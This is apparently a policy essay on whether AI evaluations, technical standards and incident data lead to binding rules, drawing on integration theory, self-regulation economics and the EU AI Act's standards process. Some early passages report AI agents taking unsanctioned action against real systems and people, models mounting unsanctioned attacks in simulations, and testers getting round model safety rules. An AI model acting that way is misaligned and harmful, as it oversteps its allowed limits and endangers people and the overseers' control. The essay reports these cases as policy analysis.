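# How technical AI standards, evaluations and incident data lead to binding rules, and when they do not

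## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Governments, standards bodies, companies and non-profit groups test frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), agree on specifications and record what goes wrong. Almost none of this technical work is binding, which is partly why it attracts so little controversy. But many of the people who do it or fund it expect it to lead eventually to laws on liability for harm, licences for powerful models, or the computing power used to train them.

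Officials describe that link in different ways. In January 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that the federal government's testing of AI models is "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", meaning the agencies that each supervise one industry, as MeriTalk reported. He was preparing a bill to give the federal testing body a permanent basis in statute. In a post of 12 October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, set out the practices that it thinks developers most urgently need, but said that it does not seek to mandate requirements.

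On the day of that post, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to a pending cyber security bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A body that sets no binding rules can therefore work very close to where they are made, but it is much harder to establish whether its work helps to cause them.

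### The technical work and the bodies that do it

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. UK AISI has published results of all three kinds. The models it tested had a success rate of under 9% at apprentice-level cyber security tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from DSIT, the British science and technology ministry. In September 2026, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Its testers needed minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one.

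A technical standard is a published specification that a recognised body has agreed. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) starts from the International Organization for Standardization's looser description, "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". Standards are voluntary unless a law gives them effect. A standard can begin with a government proposal. In *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, for example, UK ministers proposed a voluntary code of practice on securing AI systems and planned to base a global technical standard on it.

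Incident data are records of harms and near misses. In July 2026 UK AISI disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites that disclosure and the public AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The paper treats such counts as a sign of a rising pattern, not as a complete picture.

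Incident counts depend on how an incident is defined, and writing that definition is also technical work. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their central term, "SI control incident", as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits or oversight. If an attacker steers the agent with planted text, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the term is not meant to cover such attacks. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

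Five bodies come up again and again in this field:

- NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, develops measurement methods and technical standards, and NIST traces that work back more than 120 years.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the unit of NIST that tests advanced models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the form in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, but most of the record uses the older abbreviation.
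- UK AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes. It has no power to approve or ban them.
- CEN-CENELEC is the joint name of two European standards bodies, which are writing the standards that the European Commission requested for the EU's AI Act.
- METR is a US non-profit that measures how long and how difficult a task AI models can complete without help. It also compares frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one.

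### The legal destinations

A binding rule is a duty that a court or authority can enforce with a fine, damages, an order or a refusal of permission. The three destinations people usually have in mind for technical work would use it in quite different ways.

Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. In a negligence case, the court compares the defendant's conduct with a standard of care, which is the conduct it expects of a reasonable actor, and technical practice can help show what was reasonable. In the autumn of 2026, the White House and several AI companies released a voluntary commitment to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that after an accident, such audits would help courts tell negligence from a gap in the best practice of the time. This would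 not require new legislation.

Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model without official permission. The usual comparison is with the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before sale. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, objects that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body, that both the industry and its opponents would pressure that body, and that it would concentrate too much power. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a milder first step in which developers would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. He suggested that this could later become mandatory.

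Compute regulation bases legal duties on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A single chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. The threshold determines which models the law's duties apply to. Developers may still exceed it, so "compute regulation" includes rules much less strict than a cap.

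### Sequence, cause and strategy

The claim that technical work leads to regulation can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest version of the claim is that technical work comes before binding rules. This is easy to confirm, since legislators can hardly regulate something that nobody has described or measured. It is also easy to overrate, because tracing statutes back to their origins misses the technical work that never led to one. To help correct for this, we can look at the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Almost no evaluation body in the sample had the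 power to act on its findings, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The figures exclude the United States and China. They also describe a single date, 30 July 2026, so they can't distinguish rules that are late from rules that will never come. Even so, technical activity without legal force seems to be the norm in these jurisdictions.

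The causal reading makes a stronger claim, that without the technical work the rule would not have come, or would have come later or in a weaker form. Spillover, a term from neofunctionalism (a theory of European integration), means that technical work done for a limited purpose causes binding rules rather than merely preceding them. There is a reasonable argument for expecting it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* links uncertainty about how best to evaluate AI systems to uncertainty about what the law should require, and better evaluations would presumably reduce both. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, counts the company's voluntary commitments and its testing partnership with CAISI among the existing building blocks of a federal safety regime.

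But removing an obstacle to a rule does not give anyone a reason to pass it. In a Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues review, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that meaningful global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis. If national legislatures also act only after a crisis, technical work may supply the content of the rule that follows.

The third reading is that people do the technical work in order to get the rule. Some are open about this. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that their preferred way of "pacing" AI development, if pacing proves necessary, will be impossible without preparation now, including technology for verifying what developers do. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, so they want to make pacing possible without committing to it. Karnofsky (2024),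 in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, saw a looser connection between the work and the rule. He compared companies' early safety commitments to minimum viable products, rough first versions that their makers then improve, and he wanted policymakers to encourage that process instead of either imposing detailed rules or waiting for the science to mature.

Others do the same work for different ends. At Obernolte's hearing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also supported writing CAISI into law, but he valued standards for helping the technology spread across industries. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) says readers should not take its safety practices as policy that must be enacted. DSIT likewise wrote that UK AISI's first report on AI trends makes no policy recommendations, while the UK government's *AI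 Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists informing policy decisions among the report's uses. These statements are consistent, because the people who run a test control their own purpose but have little control over what ministers do with the result. UK AISI's disclaimer of October 2026 is therefore evidence about its strategy, but very little evidence about whether its work leads to binding rules.

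Voluntary technical work can also weaken the demand for binding rules or take their place, an effect called displacement. The Cato Institute's analysts welcome the White House commitment partly because they expect it to quell some of the concerns behind calls for further regulation.

### Copied laws and commissioned standards

Two other processes produce law that appears to result from technical work. One is copying between jurisdictions. OpenAI's blueprint, as Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it, would write California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then override the states. If Congress agreed, the immediate source of the federal text would be state legislation. Evaluations or company frameworks may well have shaped SB 53, but treating the federal act as a new case of spillover would count that influence twice.

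The other is a law that commissions its own standards. The EU passed the AI Act first, leaving the detail to harmonised standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a similar order for the United States, in which Congress would create the duty and a regulator would then set standards using industry practice, government analysis and independent research. Technical work in such a scheme affects how much the duty demands, which may matter more to a developer than anything in the statute itself, but it does not explain why the duty exists.

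### Four tests

Four questions help to separate spillover from these look-alikes.

| Test | What would point towards spillover | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Reuse.** Does the rule reuse the technical text or measure? | The same definition, threshold or procedure in both documents | Stock terms that are older than the technical work |
| **Reliance.** Did the rule's makers rely on the work? | Drafts, hearings, explanatory notes or drafters' own accounts that draw on it | Citations that decorate a decision already taken |
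| **Counterfactual.** Would the rule probably have come anyway? | Comparable places that lacked the work and passed no such rule | An accident or scandal in the same months |
| **Force.** Does the result bind? | A fine, damages, an order or a refusal of permission behind the duty | Firm wording with no penalty attached |

The counterfactual test is the hardest of these, and its answer will usually be a judgement of probability. Force is easier to test, though some cases are hard to classify. RAND has sketched four ways of applying security standards to AI developers. Government-enforced standards are clearly binding, unlike self-regulation, but the other two are less clear. An industry consortium that certifies its members can withhold a certificate, but this is not a legal penalty. Official authorisation to supply federal agencies binds only companies that want to sell to them. De facto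 licensing is also hard to classify, because the arrangement is legally voluntary but developers wait for official agreement before they release a model. A voluntary promise may also become enforceable after it is made. The Cato Institute notes the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break public commitments.

Narayan's amendments show how the tests apply to a current case. There is little evidence of reuse so far. The term "near misses" appears in both his announcement and the American incident practices, but the American document came out four days after his speech, and safety engineers in other industries used the term long before. Reliance is plausible because he named UK AISI as one of the bodies that will work out how to contain incidents involving agents, but the bill's explanatory notes and the debates on it would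 be better evidence.

It is less clear whether the government would have proposed the amendments without the technical work. A cyber security bill was already before Parliament, and a run of break-ins by AI agents had given ministers a reason to amend it whether or not anyone had published best practice. Yet many of those break-ins happened during evaluations. If they moved the government, technical work did help to cause the rule, but through evaluations that went wrong, which is not how its practitioners intend to influence rules. The amendments have no binding force for now because they have only been announced. Infosecurity Magazine points out that much will depend on which organisations a reporting duty would cover and what would count as "frontier".

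## Theories of how technical cooperation leads to binding rules or replaces them

A single case, such as Narayan's amendments, can rarely show whether technical work causes binding rules. Theories help by describing a mechanism, which we can use to work out what other evidence to look for. For example, if tests lead to law because testers run into problems that only compulsion can solve, there should be a record of those problems and of someone asking for compulsion.

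The most relevant theories are much older than AI policy. Scholars of European integration gave "spillover" its political meaning while trying to explain why governments that had pooled their authority over coal and steel later did the same in many other areas. The displacement of binding rules has a separate literature, mostly by economists and political scientists who study why companies restrain themselves before any law requires it.

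### Mitrany's functionalism

In 1943 David Mitrany published *A Working Peace System*, the founding text of functionalism. He proposed that international cooperation begin with specific tasks. Shipping, aviation and disease control each require cooperation between a different set of countries, so he wanted each to have its own international agency, with no more power than the task needs. Many other plans for the post-war world began with a constitution under which states would give up some of their sovereignty. Mitrany expected states to refuse, and he thought that a federation of only some of them would produce larger rivals instead of peace.

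Mitrany expected such agencies to multiply. Cooperation in one field would reveal the need for it in the next, people would come to rely on the services, and governments would find it harder and harder to break away. This would not require anyone to win an argument about sovereignty. The Universal Postal Union, through which governments had set common rules for foreign mail since the 1870s, suggests that at least the first step, cooperation in one field, is realistic.

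The theory depends on strong assumptions: that experts know enough to do the task, that governments don't sabotage it, and that technical questions stay separate from political ones. Mitrany also explained little about how an agency gains the power to bind a government or company that objects. This gap matters little for the postal union, because a country that leaves it mostly harms its own mail. It matters more for AI, because a developer may well gain by keeping a dangerous model away from testers.

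### Haas and the three kinds of spillover

The American political scientist Ernst Haas tried to add the missing account of politics. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) used the European Coal and Steel Community as a case study of how a political community forms across national borders, and his theory became known as neofunctionalism. He defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their loyalties, expectations and activities towards a new centre, whose institutions have or claim jurisdiction over the existing states (reproduced in Niemann and Schmitter, 2009).

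In this account, unions, companies, parties and officials pursue their own interests, and they turn to the new institutions when these seem more useful than the national ones. None of them has to want a united Europe. The encyclopedia.com entry *International Integration* describes spill-over as a central institution gaining new powers and tasks because interest groups, parties and bureaucracies have changed what they demand and expect.

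Textbooks usually distinguish three kinds of spillover. Functional spillover occurs when people cannot finish one task without taking on another. Political spillover occurs when interest groups redirect their expectations and lobbying to the new body. Cultivated spillover occurs when the body's own officials promote its expansion, for example by drafting proposals and brokering deals between governments. Later writers added this third label.

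All three appear in the history of coal and steel. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating this High Authority in 1951. It began work in 1952 under Jean Monnet, the French official who had devised the plan, and could take binding decisions, raise a levy on production and fine companies.

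The functional pressure came from transport. Coal is heavy and cheap, so freight makes up much of its price. Railways treated a border crossing as the end of one journey and the start of another, so they applied their fixed charges twice to foreign coal. This reduced the benefit of abolishing coal tariffs, and in 1955 the six governments agreed on through rates for international journeys. The step was modest, and the treaty's drafters had foreseen the problem.

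Political spillover took longer. The German Social Democrats voted against the coal and steel treaty, but in 1957 they voted for the Treaties of Rome, which created the European Economic Community and Euratom, its counterpart for atomic energy. In an example of cultivated spillover, Pierre Uri, an economist on the High Authority's staff, drafted much of the 1956 report on which the governments based those treaties.

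The move from the Coal and Steel Community to the Economic Community is a good case of spillover by the tests of reuse and reliance. The new institutions closely resembled the old ones, and a High Authority official had helped to design them. It is less certain whether the Economic Community would have been created without the Coal and Steel Community. The Dutch government had been calling for a general customs union since the early 1950s, partly because it thought that integrating one sector at a time would never be enough. Monnet had higher hopes for atomic energy, which looked like the natural next sector, but Euratom turned out to matter far less than the common market.

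### The failed defence community and the limits of the analogy

The plan for a European army failed. In October 1950 the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a force that would let West Germany rearm, as Washington wanted, without giving it a national army. The six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952, but the French National Assembly blocked it on 30 August 1954 by 319 votes to 264. Two years of joint work on coal and steel had not persuaded enough deputies to merge the French army with the German one.

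Defenders of Haas can reply, probably rightly, that the army was never a case of spillover, since Pleven proposed it in response to the Korean War, before the coal and steel treaty existed. The vote still counts against the wider hope, held more by Mitrany than by Haas, that habits of technical cooperation carry over to later projects. But the failure did not stop economic cooperation, which the six foreign ministers took up again at Messina in June 1955, less than a year later.

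A bigger difficulty in applying the theory to AI is that the High Authority could fine companies from the start, whereas UK AISI and CAISI have no binding authority to extend. The High Authority's history therefore shows binding authority spreading from one sector to others, rather than voluntary technical work becoming binding. The governments' decision to grant that authority was itself political, made largely to settle the future of German heavy industry.

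Haas's later book, *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), covers a less famous case that is closer to AI standards: the International Labour Organization, in which governments, employers and unions write labour standards together. Schmitter, Ruggie and colleagues, in an introduction to Haas's legacy, consider it a much clearer version of his theory than *The Uniting of Europe* and regret that scholars of the EU cite only the earlier book. The organization's conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. What makes a country ratify such a convention is probably a better guide to whether AI standards will become law than how the High Authority acquired new sectors.

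### Why European events stopped fitting the theory

*International Integration* (Haas 1961) described the nation-state as "in full retreat in Europe" and asked whether other regions could imitate the European example. In 1965 the Commission, the Economic Community's executive, proposed a package that combined farm funding, which France wanted, with an independent income for the Community and more power for its parliament. The package was a clear case of cultivated spillover. Charles de Gaulle halted the nation-state's retreat by keeping French ministers away from the Council for about seven months. The compromise that brought them back in January 1966 allowed a government, in practice, to block a majority vote on matters it considered very important.

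Haas backed away from his theory in stages. By 1970 he had dropped the shift of loyalties from his definition of integration. In *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* (1975) he wrote that the study of regional integration should be subordinate to the study of interdependence more generally. His reason, roughly, was that governments no longer handled each new problem by building on their shared institutions. They took monetary and energy problems to whichever forum suited them, often not a European one. He withdrew much of this verdict in an introduction to the 2004 reprint of his first book. Rosamond argues in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* (2005) that critics have read the theory as more static and stylised than it is, and that Haas always meant it to develop.

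The most useful correction came from Philippe Schmitter, who had studied under Haas. In 1970 he separated the range of tasks an institution covers from its authority over them, two things that the word "spillover" combines. Either can rise, fall or stay the same, so there are many outcomes besides spillover. The last column below applies five of them to a body that tests AI models.

| Outcome | Range of tasks | Authority | For a model-testing body |
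|---|---|---|---|
| Spill-over | Wider | Greater | It tests more kinds of risk, and developers must act on the results |
| Spill-around | Wider | Unchanged | It signs more agreements and tests more models, all voluntarily |
| Build-up | Unchanged | Greater | It runs the same tests, but a law now requires them |
| Muddle-about | Wider | Smaller | Officials consult it on more subjects and follow its advice less |
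| Spill-back | Narrower | Smaller | It loses both tasks and influence |

In these terms, the claim about AI is mainly about build-up. People expect the existing tests, standards and reports to acquire legal force, and they care less about whether the institutions take on new subjects. Spill-around is therefore the outcome most easily mistaken for success, because a testing body can add staff, partners and publications for years without gaining any authority.

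A deeper objection is that the institutions contribute little to integration. Four decades after Haas offered his answer, Moravcsik (1998) noted that there was "little agreement" about what caused the European Community. *The Choice for Europe* argues that national governments built it through a series of bargains. Each government first worked out what it wanted, mostly from the economic interests of its own producers. They then bargained, and those that needed an agreement least got the best terms. The governments delegated power to common institutions to hold each other to what they had agreed. On this view, Uri's report was convenient, but the governments would have found someone else to draft one.

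Moravcsik's and Haas's theories can often explain the same treaty, but they differ on where preferences come from. A bargain is partly the product of spillover if earlier cooperation changed what producers and parties wanted, as the German Social Democrats' change of mind suggests, but not if they changed their minds for unrelated reasons, such as the growth of export markets. To tell which happened with an AI law, we would need to know whether evaluations or incident reports had changed anyone's position before the vote, as well as who voted for it.

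Both accounts explain integration mainly through the actions of governments and organised interests. *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (Hooghe and Marks, 2009) adds the public. For the first few decades, most voters paid little attention to integration and were content to let it happen, which scholars call permissive consensus. This changed with the Maastricht treaty of 1992, which Danish voters at first rejected. In 2005, French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution. Leaders now faced a constraining dissensus, in which they had to consider how divided publics would react before making agreements. National identity came to matter as well as economic interests, and technical arguments for closer cooperation had little effect on concerns about identity.

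The mechanism should partly apply to AI. Technical work on AI has advanced under something like a permissive consensus, and politicisation (an issue becoming salient, drawing in more actors and dividing them) could end that. But European voters objected to moving power away from their own country, which a national AI law need not do. Public attention might therefore speed up domestic rules and obstruct international ones. Hooghe and Marks give good reason to expect public involvement to change the process, but less reason to expect it to stop the process.

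### How voluntary restraint can forestall law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) bases its model of displacement on the economics of market entry, where an established company tries to make it unprofitable for a rival to enter. Here the rival is the public, and "entry" means organising to demand regulation. Organising takes time and money, so people do it only if the law they expect to get is enough of an improvement on what companies already do.

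A simplified version needs three quantities. Let *L* be the value of the law to the people who might campaign for it, *s* the value to them of the companies' voluntary restraint, and *c* the cost of campaigning. They campaign only if

*L* − *s* > *c*

so companies can prevent the campaign by offering *s* = *L* − *c*. Suppose that the law would be worth 10 and the campaign would cost 4. Voluntary restraint worth 6 is then enough. In the full model, restraint makes the public better off even if it does campaign, but it improves the public's position more if it stays at home, and this is why it deters.

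This leaves the campaigners no worse off, since they get 6 without a campaign and would have got 10 − 4 = 6 from a successful one. But people who would have benefited from the law without contributing to the campaign get 6 instead of 10. This second group might include almost everyone if the technology's accidents could harm people who never took part in the argument.

Extended to AI, which goes beyond its published results, the model may also explain why technical work can either reduce or increase the demand for law. A company framework or a voluntary testing agreement raises *s*, or at least appears to, and so makes a campaign less worthwhile. Published test failures, incident data and ready-made definitions lower *c*, because campaigners no longer have to gather the evidence or draft the rule themselves. If *c* falls from 4 to 1, companies have to offer 9 to prevent the same campaign.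 The effect of technical work on the demand for law would depend heavily on whether it publicizes companies' restraint or exposes risks, and a single published evaluation can do both.

Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. This supports the first half of the theory, that companies restrain themselves because they fear a law. Testing the second half, that this restraint makes the law less likely, requires a different kind of study.

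*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether voluntary action by companies reduces demand for binding rules. Its experiments measured how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to restrain their own behaviour. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

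The result for officials and activists is more striking than the one for voters, because professionals might be expected to know more about an industry and doubt its promises. But the experiments recorded only what people wanted after they learned of a programme. They did not follow an actual bill, and legislatures also hear from lobbyists, rival companies and the victims of accidents. The study is therefore strong evidence that voluntary programmes can reduce demand for regulation, but much weaker evidence about how often they prevent a law.

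If Malhotra and colleagues' finding on full participation carries over to AI, a commitment that covers the whole industry should weaken demand for law more than one that some prominent developers have not joined. A developer that stays out may even help the case for regulation, because campaigners can cite it as an example of a company that voluntary commitments do not cover.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, used two studies to test competing hypotheses about how companies' adoption of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs affects support for a law. Support might fall because the problem seems to be being dealt with. It might instead rise, for instance because it is hard to call a practice unaffordable once several companies have adopted it, or because people come to see the practice as normal.

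Some voluntary agreements that appear to displace binding rules probably do not. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) presents a model in which governments may turn to voluntary agreements, a weak tool, because political opposition has already made environmental taxes impossible. In that case, the opposition explains both the agreement and the missing tax, and abolishing the agreement would not produce the tax. Anyone who blames a voluntary AI scheme for the lack of a statute therefore has to show that the statute could have passed without the scheme.

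Voluntary action may also delay law without preventing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models regulators, companies and boycotting activists, concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Because AI changes so quickly, a delay of two or three years could matter about as much as the law never passing. The delay would also make it hard to tell displacement from slow spillover until the law passed.

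### Soft law and hard law

International lawyers have had a similar argument about hard law, which in the simplest usage means binding obligations, and soft law, which means rules and principles that do not bind. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, prefer a scale with three dimensions, proposed by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. A rule is harder if it is more precise, creates a stronger obligation, and gives a third party such as a court the power to interpret it. Technical work can make a rule much more precise without changing the other two dimensions, which is one reason a detailed standard can look closer to law than it is.

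Shaffer and Pollack write that most earlier scholars treated soft and hard law as alternatives or as complements, with soft law often preparing the way for hard law. They add that states and companies also use one to counter the other. A government that dislikes a treaty can promote a voluntary code that conflicts with it, and hope that courts and other governments will follow the code. Their main example is the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

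They also argue that if the powerful states agree, usually because they have little to lose to each other, soft law tends to develop into hard law, as the older literature describes. If those states disagree, and the choice of rule decides who gains, each side takes its case to the forum where it is strongest. States choose hard law when they are sure of their interests and have enough support, and otherwise settle for soft law.

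A conflict of this kind can change the technical work. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body, writes food standards that governments may adopt or ignore. Since 1995, national measures that conform to Codex standards have been presumed to comply with a World Trade Organization agreement, which has given delegates much more reason to fight over every text. Shaffer and Pollack call this the hardening of soft law, and they think it makes members of soft-law bodies less able to share information and persuade each other. The same could happen with technical AI standards. They are easy to agree on partly because little depends on them, and companies and governments that expect them to become law have a reason to stop agreeing.

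### The spillover argument for AI, premise by premise

The argument that technical work on AI will lead to binding rules has five premises. The first and last are necessary. The second, third and fourth correspond to functional, political and cultivated spillover, and any one of these might create enough pressure.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first and last premises each have an 80% chance of being true and the three middle premises each have an independent 50% chance. If one source of pressure is enough, the argument's probability of success is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5³) × 0.8, or 56%. If it needs all three, the probability is 8%. Independence is a generous assumption, because a voluntary scheme that reassures everyone would weaken all three sources together.

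1. Technical work gives lawmakers something that they need and would otherwise lack, such as a workable definition, threshold or test procedure. The trouble is that lawmakers often manage without. They can use a rough proxy such as training compute, or leave the details until later, as the EU did. Better evaluations would then improve the rules without making them any more likely. Drafting histories could decide the matter. They would support the premise if legislators had dropped a duty because nobody could measure compliance, and had taken it up again once somebody could.

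2. The work runs into a gap that voluntary cooperation cannot close. Testers might be unable to get access to the models that worry them most, or an incident database might miss the companies with the most to hide. Against this, another voluntary agreement is nearly always cheaper than a statute, so the likely result is spill-around. The case to watch for is a major developer that refuses or withdraws access. If officials respond by seeking a legal power aimed at that refusal, the premise looks sound. If they offer the developer easier terms, it does not.

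3. The people whom the work affects shift their demands towards binding rules. Companies that pay for testing may want their rivals to pay too, and campaigners can use published results. Displacement theory predicts the opposite, and the experiments on environmental programmes are the best evidence for it. A similar experiment on AI would help. Researchers could describe developers' voluntary testing to one randomly chosen group of voters, officials and activists, describe what the tests found to a second, tell a third neither, and then ask all of them what law they want. For companies, lobbying records would be more informative than surveys. It means little if a company supports a law that requires what it already does, particularly if the law would also override stricter state rules. Support for a duty that goes beyond its own practice would mean much more.

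4. Officials and experts can press for binding rules without losing the cooperation that their work depends on. The Commission's overreach in 1965 is the obvious warning, and a testing body that relies on voluntary access has even less protection. UK AISI's statement that it does not seek to mandate requirements may partly reflect this. Quieter influence of the kind that Uri had remains possible, but it is harder to document. The relevant comparison is of a testing body's access, budget and mandate before and after its leaders publicly support compulsion. If developers go on sharing their models, officials have more room than the objection allows.

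5. A government with the power to act adopts the rule, and keeps it once the issue becomes contentious. Moravcsik's argument is at its most forceful here, because governments may act only when domestic interests or an outside shock make it worth their while. To find out whether technical work matters as well, we would compare places with similar politics but different amounts of technical work, and places with similar technical work but different politics. If rules follow elections, lobbying and accidents regardless of how good the methods are, Moravcsik's reading is the better one. If places with similar politics legislate sooner where evaluators have done more, spillover is more plausible. Repeal matters too, since a rule that technical work helped to create can still disappear under the next government.

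## Technical standards that acquire legal force

A voluntary technical standard can acquire legal force in two main ways. The European Union usually imposes a broad legal duty, then commissions a standard that companies can follow to show they meet it. American agencies more often make an existing standard from a private body compulsory by citing it in a regulation. The EU used its usual method for AI, but the standards came late, and in 2026 it postponed the duties they were meant to support.

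### The European method

Since 1985, under what it calls the New Approach, the EU has limited much of its product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the detail to harmonised standards, as the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, explains. The AI Act of 2024 applies this method to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI that forms part of products such as medical devices and lifts. An essential requirement becomes a checkable specification in five steps:

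1. The law sets the requirement in general terms. Article 12, for example, requires high-risk systems to keep records of their operation.
2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write standards. It finalised its AI request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. According to Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, the request covers ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity.
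3. CEN-CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the text. More than 1,000 experts take part, mostly through their national standards bodies, which comment on the draft at the "enquiry" stage and normally hold a formal vote later. An annex, known as Annex Z, matches the clauses of the standard to the articles of the law.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law, usually with the help of outside consultants. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
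5. Under Article 40, authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. This is the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's revised request describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, which include record-keeping.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that the legal effect comes from the citation, not the standard itself. For example, CEN-CENELEC had published the first AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, by the end of July 2026, but it took legal effect only on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). For about eleven weeks, companies could buy and follow the standard without gaining any presumption of conformity.

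Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that doesn't adequately address fundamental rights. It can do this only if no suitable standard is in place or on its way. Following these specifications creates the same presumption of conformity. A provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) may depart from them, but it must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

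### Following the logging requirement

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs should help people identify dangerous situations, monitor the system after its sale and check how it operates in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out for themselves what to record.

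Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool logs each applicant's score but not the version of the model that produced it. An update then pushes older applicants down the rankings, and because customers installed it at different times, an investigator can't tell which rankings it affected. The company could argue that its logs satisfied Article 12, and the article's wording does not clearly settle whether they did. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard could require systems to log the model's version, its inputs and outputs, and any calls to outside tools, to synchronise their clocks, and to protect the logs against tampering.

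Two standards are meant to fill this gap. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, provides the technical specification. The European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and adds an Annex Z that links the European standard to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international text had reached the final draft stage and the European text had reached the enquiry stage. Neither seems to have appeared in the Official Journal by early December 2026, when the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) described EN 18286 as the first AI Act standard to appear there.

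| Stage for Article 12 | What the provider must do | What it may gain or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Request and drafting | Nothing, though it may send experts through a national standards body | Some influence over the text |
| Enquiry (from June 2026) | Nothing, though it may comment or start building to the draft | The final text may differ |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Choose between the standard and a design of its own | The presumption, if it follows the standard |
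| Duty applies (December 2027 or August 2028) | Build the logging, document it, assess the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach |

A provider may legally ignore the cited standard, but it must then describe its own solution in the system's technical documentation and, if an authority asks, show that the solution meets Article 12. It may also follow part of a standard and gain the presumption of conformity for what that part covers.

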